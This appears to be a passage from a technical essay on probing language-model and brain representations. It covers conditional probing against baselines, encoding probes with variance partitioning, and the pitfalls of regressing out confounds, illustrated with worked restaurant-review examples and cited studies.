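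This effect is smaller for the other properties. For grammatical relations, conditioning reduces the fall from 0.119 to 0.089 bits, and it barely changes the results for named entities. On both measures, sentiment peaks at layer 7 (0.181 bits baselined and 0.188 conditional) and is much lower by layer 12. Single words carry less information about these properties, so the later layers have less word-level information to lose.

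The baseline, a linear probe on word embeddings, probably misses some of what the word alone determines, because a linear probe can't assign an arbitrary tag to each word in a large vocabulary. If RoBERTa's first layer only rearranged this information into a form that a linear probe could read, the information would still count toward its score. The first layer reaches 0.194 bits for coarse part of speech, compared with a maximum of 0.227 at layer 8, and the study doesn't show how much of that comes from context. A baseline with a separate indicator for every common word would help to settle this. The problem matters less when comparing later layers, because they all have the same baseline.

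### Signs of estimation error in the same tables

In theory, an extra input can't raise the loss of the best probe in V. But when Hewitt and colleagues added the baseline to RoBERTa's representations, the loss rose from 0.545 to 0.549 bits for sentiment at layer 4 and from 0.168 to 0.171 for named entities at layer 8. These increases come from imperfect training, overfitting or the limited number of test examples.

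The tables also give a rough estimate of the error, because they report the baseline-only result twice, once from the single-layer probes and once from the two-layer probes, and the two values should be equal. The losses are 0.336 and 0.335 bits for coarse part of speech, and 0.643 and 0.639 bits for sentiment. The sentiment scores are noisier, as expected, because sentiment has one label per sentence instead of one per word.

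The study reports no uncertainty intervals, and its scores come from development sets, which researchers normally use for tuning. The baselined part-of-speech score falls by 0.044 bits, which is far larger than these discrepancies, and the finer tags show the same pattern. The main finding, that conditioning removes most of the decline, therefore looks safe. It is much less clear whether the remaining decline of 0.007 bits is real.

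### Choosing what to exclude

Hewitt describes a baseline as a way to specify what information a score should exclude. A conditional score therefore measures only information beyond the chosen baseline, and different baselines rule out different explanations.

| Baseline | Explanation it tests | What can still produce a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (counts of each word) or other text features | The vocabulary gives the target away | Word order, or combinations of words that the probe cannot form from the counts |
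| Static embeddings | The word itself gives the target away | Anything in the context, including neighbouring words that correlate with the target |
| Activations of an untrained network | The input and the network's architecture are enough | Anything the network learned, including the confound |
| The model's output entropy (how uncertain it is about the next token) | The model's uncertainty gives the target away | Any other property of the input |

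Label frequencies also need care, because they can vary from item to item. *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) used probes to predict which ingredients a language model would leave out of a dish. Every probe beat the 65.0% accuracy of always guessing the more common answer. But some ingredients are left out far more often than others, whatever the dish. Guessing the usual answer for each ingredient was right 77.4% of the time, and probes on only some layers beat that, by a modest margin.

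Text alone can be a strong baseline for a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* re-examined a published finding that the language model Llama-2 represents where places are. Counts of short letter sequences in the place names, without any language model, predicted the coordinates of places around the world with an R² of 0.61. The published probes did much better, recovering 63–77% of the variance that the letter counts left unexplained. For places within New York City, however, the letter counts reached an R² of 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the published probe on the smaller model and 0.36 on the larger one. Many of these names contain a borough or a number, so the probes' scores are poor evidence that Llama-2 represents where places are within the city.

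The paper obtained a similar result for probes that read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from a chatbot's activations. The probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, and a classifier on the words of the conversation scored 0.92 to 0.98. These conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attribute, so the activations could add little to the words. In both cases the paper compares separate scores, as baselined probing does, so the comparisons weaken the original evidence but do not show that the activations add nothing.

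The model's output is a natural baseline for judging whether probing its activations is worthwhile. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (2026) uses a probe to decode from a model's hidden states how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question, and compares the probe with two output baselines. One picks whichever of four answer codes the model scores highest. The other trains a linear classifier on all four scores, which is a fairer test because the classifier can correct for biases such as favouring the first code.

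Adding the output to a probe on the representation instead tests whether the output provides information that the probe can't get from the representation. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), adding a sentence's log-probability to a grammaticality probe brought no consistent improvement. This suggests that the log-probability adds little to what the probe can get from the hidden states. It does not show that the hidden states contain anything beyond the log-probability, since two identical inputs would give the same result. Testing that requires using the log-probability as the baseline and adding the hidden states.

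*How High Is 0.6?* recommends stating the baseline before looking at any probe scores and, if no choice is obvious, reporting several baselines of increasing strength.

### Tool calls and a stronger baseline

In *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, Sun and Kazakov (2026) show how much a stronger baseline can change the result. They ran the language model Qwen3-32B as a customer-service agent for a simulated shop. The agent calls tools, and one call often needs the output of another. For example, it looks up a user's ID and passes it to a tool that looks up orders. The probe's target was whether the output of one call supplied an argument to a later one. The dataset had 1,129 pairs of calls from 105 conversations, and 286 of the pairs were dependent.

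The order of the calls is itself quite predictive, since a customer-service agent follows much the same routine each time. A baseline of five numbers describing the positions of the two calls had an AUROC of 0.792. Adding the activations raised it to 0.869, a gain of 0.078 (95% interval 0.032 to 0.127). When the researchers added the names of the two tools to the baseline, its AUROC rose to 0.823 and the gain from the activations fell to 0.041 (0.019 to 0.062). So the tool names account for about half of what the activations added beyond position.

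A baseline can also be too strong to be useful. The researchers labelled a pair of calls as dependent if at least four consecutive characters from the first call's output appeared in the second call's arguments. A baseline that included the result of this string match would predict every label perfectly. No representation could improve on it, so the comparison could not show whether the network tracks dependencies. The researchers instead compared the activations with a decoder that used 36 features, including partial text overlap. The decoder scored 0.830, and the activations alone scored 0.039 higher.

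The paper calls some results "conditional" that are actually baselined scores, meaning the score from the activations alone minus the score from position alone. For indirect dependencies, where one call feeds another through calls in between, the activations scored 0.986 and position 0.823, and the paper reports the difference of 0.163 as a conditional contribution. A true conditional score would be almost the same here, because adding position to the activations barely changed their score. On TaskBench, a benchmark in which the model plans all its calls at once, the same subtraction gives −0.02. Sun and Kazakov take this to mean that the activations contribute nothing beyond position, but a baselined score near zero can't establish that.

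Conditional scores can also mislead when the data change and the baseline stays the same, because the baseline may leave less of the target unexplained. *How High Is 0.6?* trained small transformers to pool the results of simulated studies. The right weight for each study depends partly on how much the true effect varies between studies, which the network has to infer. The probe's target was the total weight, and the baseline was each study's sampling error. When sampling error became the main source of variation, the conditional gain in R² fell from 0.58 to 0.31, mostly because less gain was available. The most that any linear probe on the full data could gain fell from 0.62 to 0.33, and the network's representation captured about 95% of the available gain both times.

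### Physics problems with irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, tested activations against a baseline built mostly from signals that are easier to obtain. They studied physics problems that contain an irrelevant detail. In one example, a 2.0 kg object moves at 6.0 m/s, the laboratory floor has an area of 10 m², and the task is to find the object's kinetic energy. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answers 36 joules whether the floor area is 10 m² or 80 m², but it assigns that answer a probability 2.8 times lower with the larger floor.

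The researchers wrote 155 families of four such problems, identical except for the irrelevant detail, and used computer algebra to check that the detail could not affect the answer. They called a family sensitive if changing the detail lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5 nats (dividing the probability by about 1.65 or more). The probe was trained to predict whether a family was sensitive. The main comparison covered 135 families, of which 70 were sensitive.

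The baseline used nine numbers, including the entropy of the model's next-token prediction, the average log-probability of the correct answer, and the length of the prompt. A classifier using only these numbers had an AUROC of 0.705. Adding the hidden states raised it to 0.772, a gain of 0.067 with an interval of −0.001 to 0.137. The interval barely includes zero, so the data are compatible with a substantial gain or with none.

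The baseline also did worse than it should have. A classifier fitted to entropy alone had an AUROC of 0.727, and a well-trained classifier on all nine numbers, which include entropy, should do at least about as well. If the baseline had matched entropy alone, the gain from the hidden states would have been 0.045 instead of 0.067. The tuning also looks unstable. The researchers tuned the regularization separately in each of five divisions of the data and selected values of 0.01, 0.01, 100, 10 and 0.01. So few families may not have been enough to tune even a small classifier reliably.

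The gain also depends on the measure. AUROC measures only how well the classifier ranks the families. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved only from 0.229 to 0.224 when the researchers added the hidden states to the nine numbers. The hidden states alone scored 0.204, so combining them with the nine numbers made the predictions worse. This also happened with RoBERTa's sentiment scores, and it is a sign of estimation error. The study doesn't report this comparison in bits, and the gain in bits could be small.

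Mishra and colleagues also compared the hidden states directly with entropy and found a difference in AUROC of 0.033, with an interval of −0.074 to 0.141. They suggest that the hidden states already contain much of the information that later appears in the output distribution. That may be right, but a joint probe on entropy and the hidden states would test it more directly.

Their broader recommendation seems sound. The hidden states had an advantage of 0.11 over a classifier on the words of the prompt and 0.19 over the input embeddings, so anyone who had used only those baselines would have reported a clear success.

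### Practical errors that change the score

A penalty on large weights can create a spurious conditional gain. In the restaurant reviews with an agreement rate of 0.9, the food and service opinions have a correlation of 0.8 when both are coded as +1 or −1. If training minimizes only the mean squared error, a probe that predicts the service opinion from the food opinion gives the food opinion a weight of 0.8 and explains 64% of the variance. Adding the sum of the squared weights to the loss reduces the weight to 0.4 and the explained variance to 48%.

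If we add a representation that consists of 100 copies of the food opinion, the joint probe can spread the same total weight over 101 numbers, which makes the sum of the squared weights 101 times smaller. The penalty then has almost no effect, and the joint probe explains 64%. The representation seems to add 16 percentage points, although it contains no more information about the service than the baseline does. Real representations also often contain many numbers that carry overlapping information.

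Tuning the baseline probe separately solves this, since with 2,000 reviews its tuned penalty would be close to zero. But a joint probe with thousands of inputs could overfit under the same light penalty and hide a real gain. The joint probe may need a strong penalty on R and a weak one on B, so it is better to tune the two separately. *Same Evidence, Different Target* uses one regularization value for its trained baselines by default, although some have four inputs and others have a large set of text features. It reports tuned versions separately, so readers can check whether the default put any baseline at a disadvantage.

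Having related items in both the training and test data usually favours the representation. Thousands of activations can often identify a particular conversation, which five numbers about position can't, so a probe can reuse what it learned about that conversation in training. Sun and Kazakov avoided this by holding out whole conversations. Mishra and colleagues held out all four versions of each problem together, but in 71% of cases the training data still contained a problem built on a similar template.

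Those similar templates probably affect the result. The probe was 97% confident that one Ohm's law problem was sensitive, but the irrelevant detail had no effect on it. The problem resembled others that were sensitive, and the researchers conclude that the probe detects the type of problem better than the numbers that make it sensitive. None of the nine baseline numbers identifies the template, so detecting templates could account for some of the 0.067 gain. Holding out whole groups of similar templates would show how much of the gain it explains.

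Choosing the layer can also inflate the score. Mishra and colleagues tried all 28 layers of the model and reported the best, layer 18, without adjusting the interval for that choice. With 28 layers to choose from, the best one may have scored well partly by luck. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the layer in advance or choosing it using only the training data.

Finally, a joint probe has many more inputs than a baseline probe, so it can overfit more. The zeros in [B; 0] don't measure this effect, but a shuffled control does. The researcher reassigns the representations at random among the examples and retrains the joint probe. The shuffled representations are unrelated to the examples they are paired with, so their true conditional score is 0, and a score of −0.03 bits would mean that overfitting had lowered the score by 0.03 bits.

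In a related control, Sun and Kazakov replaced the activations with those of an untrained copy of the network. The AUROC fell by 0.053 from the position-only baseline, with an interval of −0.101 to −0.007. An untrained network's activations still carry some information about its input, but these 10,240 mostly unhelpful numbers made the probe worse. The researchers add this loss to the trained network's gain and attribute the total of 0.131 to training. That total is a fair comparison of the two networks, but the estimate of what the trained network adds beyond position is still 0.078.

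Shuffling across the whole dataset can fail to detect a false gain, because it also breaks the link between the representation and the baseline. In the penalty example, it would turn the 100 copies of the food opinion into noise, so the control would show no gain and the false gain of 16 points would look real. If the researcher shuffles only among reviews with the same food opinion, the copies stay intact and the control also gains 16 points, which shows that the original gain was false. This works when the baseline has only a few values. With a continuous baseline such as a word embedding, few examples share exactly the same value, so the researcher has to shuffle among similar ones, which makes the control approximate.

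## Predicting the representation from the property and its correlates

Conditional probing predicts the target from the representation, but a regression can also predict the representation from the target and its confounds. If removing the target makes the prediction worse, the representation varies with the target in a way that the confounds don't account for. Shen and colleagues call this an encoding probe and the ordinary kind a decoding probe.

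*Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) explains that decoding and encoding probes measure different things. A decoding probe can ignore everything in the representation except the property it predicts, so it shows whether that property is available. An encoding probe has to account for all the variation in the activations, so it shows how much of that variation each property predicts. Several properties can therefore be compared on one scale, which isn't possible with separate decoding accuracies.

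### Unique and shared variance

To apply an encoding probe to the restaurant reviews, a researcher would:

1. Write the service opinion, the food opinion and any other known properties of each review as numbers.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts every activation from all of these numbers.
3. Compute the unexplained variance on held-out reviews. This is the sum of the squared prediction errors divided by the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, or 1 − R².
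4. Drop one property, refit the regression and compute the unexplained variance again. The increase is that property's unique contribution.

With two sets of properties, A and B, three regressions are enough to divide up the explained variance:

- unique to A = R²(A, B) − R²(B)
- unique to B = R²(A, B) − R²(A)
- shared = R²(A) + R²(B) − R²(A, B)

This is called variance partitioning. For example, if we code both opinions as +1 or −1 and keep the agreement rate at 0.9, their correlation is 0.8. The table shows the results for three possible activations, each of which also contains random noise.

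| What the activation follows | R², service alone | R², food alone | R², both | Unique to service | Unique to food | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service + food | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Food only | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| Service − food | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | −0.64 |

The activation in the top row depends equally on both opinions, but dropping either one reduces the fit by only 0.09, because the other carries much of the same information. Dropping both reduces it by 0.90. Properties can therefore matter a lot even when their unique contributions are small, so it helps to drop correlated properties together as well as one at a time.

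The shared 0.72 can't be divided between service and food. The joint regression recovers the correct weights, 1 and 1, but the variance of the sum is 1 from service, 1 from food and 1.6 from the correlation between them, and any rule for splitting the 1.6 would be a convention. Shared variance also doesn't imply that both properties have an effect. An activation that follows only the food opinion still has 0.58 of its variance in the shared part, because service predicts food well. Without any conflict cases, all the explained variance would be shared, whether the activation followed service or food.

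The shared part can also be negative, for example when an activation encodes whether the service was better than the food. Neither opinion predicts this activation well alone, but together they predict most of it. The usual diagram of variance partitioning, two overlapping circles, cannot show a negative overlap.

### Brain areas that three descriptions fit

Neuroscientists developed these methods to study brain recordings. Lescroart, Stansbury and Gallant (2015), in *Fourier power, subjective distance, and object categories all provide plausible models*, used them on three brain areas that respond strongly to pictures of scenes. Different researchers had argued that these areas represent simple image patterns, distance, or the kinds of object in view. Four people looked at 1,386 photographs while functional MRI tracked blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels.

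Lescroart and his coauthors described each photograph in three ways: 9 numbers for the strength of coarse and fine patterns at different orientations (Fourier power), 5 for distance and 19 for object categories. They fitted regressions to 1,260 photographs and tested them on the other 126. Object categories gave the best predictions in two of the three areas. But all three descriptions explained mostly the same variance, and only object categories explained any that the other two did not. They concluded that the data gave no good reason to prefer one hypothesis.

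The method can separate such descriptions in some brain areas. With the same photographs, only Fourier power explained unique variance in the primary visual cortex, which is known to respond to image contrast. The average correlation between features from different descriptions was only 0.11. A simulation showed why the scene areas were harder. When the researchers generated artificial responses from the same features with semi-random weights, each description explained unique variance. With weights estimated from the scene areas, most of the variance was shared, because those areas responded most to the features that were correlated, such as distant views, sky and fine horizontal patterns. A low average correlation between two sets of properties therefore doesn't guarantee that regression will separate them.

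Finding no unique variance also doesn't show that a property has no effect. An earlier experiment with simple shapes found that pattern orientation affects one of the scene areas. Lescroart and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may have counted this effect as shared variance. They recommend choosing new photographs in which the features are less correlated but still vary over a natural range.

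Overfitting causes further problems when the sets of properties are large. In *The Hierarchical Cortical Organization of Human Speech Processing*, de Heer, Huth and colleagues (2017) described spoken stories with 80 numbers for sound frequencies, 22 for movements of the mouth and throat, and 985 for word meaning. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights. A penalty strong enough for the 985 numbers can suppress the contribution of the 22. Adding a small set to the large one also sometimes made held-out predictions worse, which produced negative partitions. The researchers adjusted the estimates by the smallest amount that made every partition zero or more. This helps with sampling error, but it would erase a real negative overlap like the one in the restaurant example.

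### Speech and text models

Shen and colleagues extended the method to language models. They studied the text model BERT and three versions of wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 layers and 768 activations per layer: a base version trained on unlabelled recordings, one fine-tuned for speech recognition, and one fine-tuned to identify speakers. The recordings and transcripts came from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings.

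The researchers used five sets of properties:

| Set | Contents |
|---|---|
| Acoustics | 25 measurements of the sound, such as pitch and loudness |
| Phonetics | The probability of each speech sound (phone) at that moment |
| Speaker | A separate indicator for each reader |
| Syntax | Part of speech, grammatical relation, depth in the sentence's syntax tree, total tree depth, word position and sentence length |
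| Lexicon | A 100-number fastText embedding of the word |

They sampled up to 15 short frames of sound from each recording (about 230,000 in total) and up to 10 word pieces from each transcript (about 180,000). They fitted ridge regressions to 80% of the data and tested them on the rest, choosing the penalty again each time they dropped a set. The results for the base models changed little when they repeated the analysis with ten other random samples. The 95% intervals for the mean differences in unexplained variance were less than 0.002 wide.

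Decoding probes on the base speech model identified the speaker with a balanced accuracy of 94.5% at layer 12 and the phone with 70.3% at layer 9. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracies for each label, so common labels don't dominate.) The higher accuracy for speakers doesn't mean that speaker identity makes up more of the representation, because the tasks have different numbers of labels and different chance levels, and a probe can reach high accuracy using a small part of the variation.

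The encoding probe gave the opposite order. In both the base and speech-recognition models, dropping acoustics or phonetics increased the unexplained variance more than dropping the speaker. The speaker contributed even less after fine-tuning for speech recognition, which rewards a model for treating different voices alike, and phonetics contributed more in the upper layers.

The speaker-identification model was very different. In layers 9 to 12, the five sets together explained most of the variance. Dropping acoustics or phonetics made almost no difference, but dropping the speaker left nearly all of the variance unexplained. A decoding probe still identified phones in the top layers with better than chance accuracy. Shen and his coauthors conclude that these layers encode the speaker almost exclusively, but they fine-tuned the model on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech that they used for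 probing, so it had already learned to tell those speakers apart. A published speaker-identification model trained on other recordings looked much like the base model. The researchers suggest the different data and differences in fine-tuning as possible reasons.

Speaker identity was also fairly easy to separate, because it overlapped little with the acoustic and phonetic features, at least for a linear method. A linear classifier using only those features identified the speaker 7.1% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for always guessing the most common speaker.

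Syntax and lexicon are harder to separate, because of the familiar link between word identity and part of speech. In BERT and both speech models tested, dropping the lexicon cost more than dropping syntax, but dropping either increased the unexplained variance. Shen and colleagues take this as evidence that the models encode syntax beyond what words alone explain. There are two reasons for caution:

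- The syntax set includes word position and sentence length, which the word embeddings barely predict (R² of about 0.01). BERT receives each word piece's position as part of its input, so position alone could account for some of the unique contribution. Dropping only part of speech and grammatical relation would be a better test.
- The embeddings are an imperfect record of the word. They predicted part of speech with 62.8% accuracy, and knowing the exact word would probably allow much better predictions. The part-of-speech labels may therefore supply information about the word that the embeddings lack.

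As in conditional probing, noisy labels for a confound can produce a false contribution. If an activation equals the true food opinion, but the researcher's food labels are wrong for 10% of reviews, the labels explain 64% of the activation's variance. Adding the service opinion raises this to 78%, a unique contribution of 14 percentage points, even though the activation doesn't depend on service.

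The lexicon's larger contribution is also partly due to the size of its embeddings. When the researchers compressed them from 100 numbers to 25, the lexicon kept about 57% of its contribution, and at 10 numbers it kept 29%. Ivanova and colleagues had warned about this with the extreme example of a list of every letter in a sentence, which would almost certainly predict activations better than syntactic labels but explain little about the network. Shen and his coauthors therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same feature set across models, such as their finding that syntax and lexicon both contribute more in BERT than in the speech models.

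They also checked whether having fewer inputs could itself explain the increases. To keep the number of inputs the same, they shuffled a set among the examples instead of dropping it. The results hardly changed.

Dropping one set of properties at a time doesn't show how much of the explained variance several sets share. *Voxelwise Encoding Models Show That Cerebellar Language Representations Are Highly Conceptual* used the same design with five sets of properties and brain recordings. It also reports the total explained variance that was not unique to any set, which gives a sense of how much the method left unassigned.

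### Properties stored in low-variance directions

Suppose a representation has two noiseless activations. The first is 10 if a review is positive about the food and −10 if it is negative. The second is 1 or −1 in the same way for the service. A linear probe can predict both opinions perfectly.

The total variance is 100 + 1 = 101. Without the service opinion, the encoding probe can still predict the food activation exactly and 64% of the variance of the service activation, leaving 0.36 unexplained. The unique contribution of service is 0.36/101, or about 0.4%. The same calculation for food gives 36/101, or about 36%.

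Conditional probing gives each opinion a score of 0.469 bits, the maximum possible at an agreement rate of 0.9. If the network multiplied its service activation by 10, the encoding probe's figure for service would rise from 0.4% to 18%. The conditional score would stay the same, because a probe without a weight penalty can compensate with a smaller weight.

The methods give different sizes for a contribution, but if one gives zero, the other should too. With ordinary linear regression and unlimited data, both give zero exactly when no activation correlates with the part of the service opinion that food can't predict. In practice, a contribution of 0.4% is easy to miss on a graph of unexplained variance. It is therefore safe to say that phonetics contributes almost nothing to the variance in the top layers of the speaker-identification model, but not that the model has discarded phonetics.

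Two properties can also explain very different amounts of a representation's variance when the task requires both equally. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 binary inputs. Each network had to output two independent properties, an easy one (the value of one input) and a hard one (whether the sum of four others was odd). The networks learned to output both perfectly on new strings. Their output layer was linear, so a linear probe on the layer before it could also decode both. But the easy property explained far more of that layer's variance, and a plot of the two directions with the most variance showed two clusters that differed only in the easy property.

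The gap arose partly because the networks learned the easy property first. Training them on the hard property first narrowed it but did not close it. Lampinen and colleagues found similar biases in larger image and language networks, although some combinations of architecture and task weakened or reversed them.

These results weaken one argument for encoding probes. Ivanova and her coauthors suggest that if two sets of properties are equally decodable, the one that explains more variance is probably closer to the network's true representation. In Lampinen's experiment, the difference in variance reflected how hard each property was to compute and when the network learned it, even though the network's output depended on both properties. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), adds that the properties that explain more variance do play a causal role in the network's behaviour. But researchers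 may overlook the other properties, especially if they don't already know to look for them.

Rescaling the activations solves part of the problem. A few activations in transformer language models have unusually large means and variances, and they can dominate the result. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) therefore divides each activation by its standard deviation before splitting language-model representations into effects of the word and its grammatical class. In the two-activation example, this would give service and food equal contributions of 18%. This rescaling would not help if the network spread the service opinion over hundreds of activations that depended mostly on the food opinion, because service would still be a small part of each one. Rescaling every direction to equal variance would handle that case but also give directions that contain only noise as much weight as any other.

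## Removing a known factor by regression or erasure

An encoding probe estimates how each activation changes with the food opinion. In residualizing, a researcher subtracts the part of each activation that the food opinion predicts, then trains an ordinary probe for service on the remainder. Erasure methods have the same aim but apply one fixed transformation to every representation, so they need food labels only to fit the transformation.

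"Removing" the food opinion could mean that no information about it remains across all reviews, or that none remains among reviews with the same opinion of the service. These requirements differ when the two opinions correlate, and many of the problems with these methods come from meeting the wrong one.

### Regressing on the confound alone

Let the representation be h = Tu + Nv, where u and v are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the opinions on service (T) and food (N) are each +1 or −1. As before, the two opinions agree 90% of the time and have a correlation of 0.8.

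Regressing h on N gives the coefficient 0.8u + v. The v is the effect of the food opinion. The 0.8u appears because people who liked the food mostly liked the service too, and a regression on food alone attributes that pattern to food. Subtracting the prediction leaves

h − N(0.8u + v) = (T − 0.8N)u.

| Service | Food | Share of reviews | Position along u, original | After regressing on food alone | After joint regression |
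|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 45% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Positive | Negative | 5% | 1 | 1.8 | 1 |
| Negative | Positive | 5% | −1 | −1.8 | −1 |
| Negative | Negative | 45% | −1 | −0.2 | −1 |

The residual is uncorrelated with food overall, since it averages 0 among food-positive reviews and among food-negative ones. But among reviews that are positive about the service, it is 0.2 if the reviewer liked the food and 1.8 if not. The gap between the two service classes' averages also shrinks from 2 to 0.72.

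Suppose that each coordinate also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A probe that reads along u classifies about 98% of the original reviews correctly, but the best possible probe on the residuals classifies about 69% correctly. Nearly all its errors are on reviews where the two opinions agree, because those now lie only 0.2 from the boundary.

The residual would be the same if the network didn't represent the food. With h = Tu, the regression coefficient is 0.8u and the residual is again (T − 0.8N)u. Residualizing on the confound alone can therefore add the confound to a representation that didn't contain it.

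### Regressing on both and subtracting one term

The remedy is to regress h on T and N together, which gives the coefficients u and v, and then subtract only Nv, leaving Tu. The gap between the service classes is still 2, and food makes no difference among reviews with the same service opinion. Tu still has a correlation of 0.8 with food, but only because service does, and lowering that correlation would damage the service signal.

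The joint regression needs conflict cases to separate the two coefficients. At an agreement rate of 0.9, their standard errors are 1.7 times as large as with uncorrelated opinions. At 0.99 they are 5 times as large, and at 1 the regression has no unique solution. If the food labels are noisy, the regression controls for only part of the food opinion, and a baseline has the same problem. A single food term also can't capture an activation that responds to a combination, such as good food after bad service, unless the researcher adds the product of T and N.

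Subtracting Nv also removes the food opinion only from the data it is applied to, so the trained probe can still respond to that opinion in new reviews. Suppose u and v overlap with a cosine of 0.7, as they might in a real network. After the subtraction, only Tu and noise remain, so with equal noise in every direction, training produces a probe that reads along u. If a new review has no food label, the researcher can't subtract Nv and has to apply the probe to the original representation, where its score is T + 0.7N and again depends on the food opinion. An erasure method avoids this because the researcher can apply the same transformation to new reviews.

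### Residualizing the activations, the labels or both

A researcher can also subtract what food predicts from the service labels. The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, named after three economists, describes when these choices are equivalent to putting the confound into the probe. Take the joint regression

T = w·h + cN + error.

According to the theorem, the same weights w result from regressing T and each activation in h separately on N, then regressing the residuals of T on the residuals of the activations. Residualizing only the activations also gives the same w, but residualizing only the labels generally doesn't.

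The table shows this for the restaurant example with negligible noise. R² is the share of variance the probe explains in the version of the labels it predicts.

| What the researcher residualizes | Score of the resulting probe on original reviews | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and labels | T | 1 |
| Activations only | T | 0.36 |
| Labels only | T − 0.8N | 1 |

Residualizing only the labels produces a bad probe with a perfect R². The probe learns to predict the residualized label, T − 0.8N, exactly, so changing a review's sentence about the food from praise to complaint would raise the "service" score by 1.6.

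The other two probes are identical, but their R² values measure different things. Food alone explains 64% of the variance in service, and the activations explain the other 36%. That 0.36 is the representation's conditional score, measured in variance instead of bits. The value of 1 is the share of the leftover variance that the activations explain.

The theorem covers ordinary least squares when every regression is fitted to the same data, but not logistic regression, probes with a penalty on large weights, or neural networks. For those, residualizing at best approximates conditional probing, and giving the probe the confound directly is simpler.

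### Fitting the regression within each fold

Researchers often score a probe by cross-validation. They divide the data into parts called folds, train the probe on all but one, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. They can fit the regression that removes the confound once on the whole dataset beforehand, or refit it on only the training folds each time.

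Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, tested regression on simulated data and on brain scans, predicting a person's sex from the scans while controlling for brain size. Fitting the regression on the whole dataset made the predictions less accurate than they should have been, and in some realistic cases significantly worse than chance. Fitting it within each cross-validation fold removed this bias.

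Regressing out a confound on the whole dataset can push a probe's score below chance. Suppose the target and the confound always match, and an activation is pure noise. After the regression, the activation has exactly zero covariance with the confound, and therefore with the target. If the training folds happen to contain a small positive relationship between the activation and the target, the test fold must contain a negative one to cancel it. The probe learns the positive relationship and applies it to the test fold, so its predictions there tend to be wrong.

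*Family lexicon*, a study that matched language-model representations of familiar people and places to brain activity, followed the safer procedure. The researchers controlled for name length by fitting a regression from it to brain activity on each training set, then using the residuals for both training and test items.

### Confound removal that helps a nonlinear probe

Even when fitted within folds, linear regression removes only the linear relationship between the representation and the known factor. In the restaurant residuals, a review is positive about the food exactly when its value is 0.2 or −1.8. A small neural network or a decision tree can learn that rule and recover the food opinion perfectly. If the original representation was just Tu, no probe could exceed 90% accuracy on food, so the regression has made the food opinion easier for a nonlinear probe to decode.

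In *Confound-leakage*, Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023) showed that regressing a confound out of the features can inflate results. In their most extreme test, they used the target itself as the confound. Removing it should have reduced predictions to chance, but with nonlinear models, weak or absent effects turned into near-perfect prediction. The increase remained when they shuffled the features, so the regression must have introduced the information. They also found that using depression as a confound led them to overestimate how well speech recordings could identify attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

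Even a tiny leak can matter. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 at random and happens to have a regression coefficient of 0.01 on food. Its residuals take four values, two for each food opinion. For the same original feature value, the residuals for the two opinions differ by only 0.02, but a decision tree can still separate them. It can therefore recover the food opinion and use it to predict service with 90% accuracy, although the original feature carried no information about either. Most activations vary continuously, which hides such small offsets. But sparse-autoencoder features are exactly zero on most inputs, so a nonlinear probe would be at particular risk if it were trained on their residuals.

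*Pitfalls in using ML to predict cognitive function performance* describes a possible case of leakage in ordinary research. Its models predicted scores on a cognitive test slightly better after the researchers removed sex, age and education, though they had expected the opposite. They suspect leakage because the confounds correlated strongly with the scores and the models used many features. The differences were too small to establish this.

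Evidence from neural network representations is clearer. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The target was pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and the confound was a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat it. The agreement rate was 0.89, almost the same as in the restaurant example. The researchers regressed the representations on chest-tube status alone and subtracted the prediction. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network then detected the tube better than before, with AUROC rising by 0.07 to 0.14 depending on the model that produced the representations.

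A simple check is to shuffle the representations among the examples before residualizing and then train the probe. Any accuracy above what a probe could reach from the label frequencies alone must come from the removal procedure.

### How much of a probe's signal is output confidence

The confound can also be a property of the model's output. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) asked whether a language model's activations show that it is about to predict the next token badly, beyond what its output probabilities show.

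Carmichael measured how bad each prediction was by the cross-entropy loss on the token. He regressed the loss on two covariates, the highest probability that the model assigned to any token and the length of the activation vector. He then trained a linear probe to predict whether the loss was higher than the regression predicted. He scored the probe with a partial Spearman correlation, which he computed by replacing all the values with their ranks, regressing both the probe's output and the loss on the covariates, and correlating the residuals.

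During training, this procedure residualizes only the labels, which could give the probe a negative weight on confidence, as in the restaurant example. But scoring residualizes both the labels and the probe's predictions, so that weight can't improve the probe's score, at least insofar as the ranks are linearly related.

On GPT-2 124M, a linear probe's correlation with the loss fell 44% after the controls, from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, the drop ranged from 44% to 76% and averaged 60%. Carmichael concludes that half to three-quarters of what such probes find is output confidence. That is a fair summary of the drop, but a partial correlation measures the relationship between the parts of the two variables that the covariates don't explain, so it isn't strictly a fraction of the original signal.

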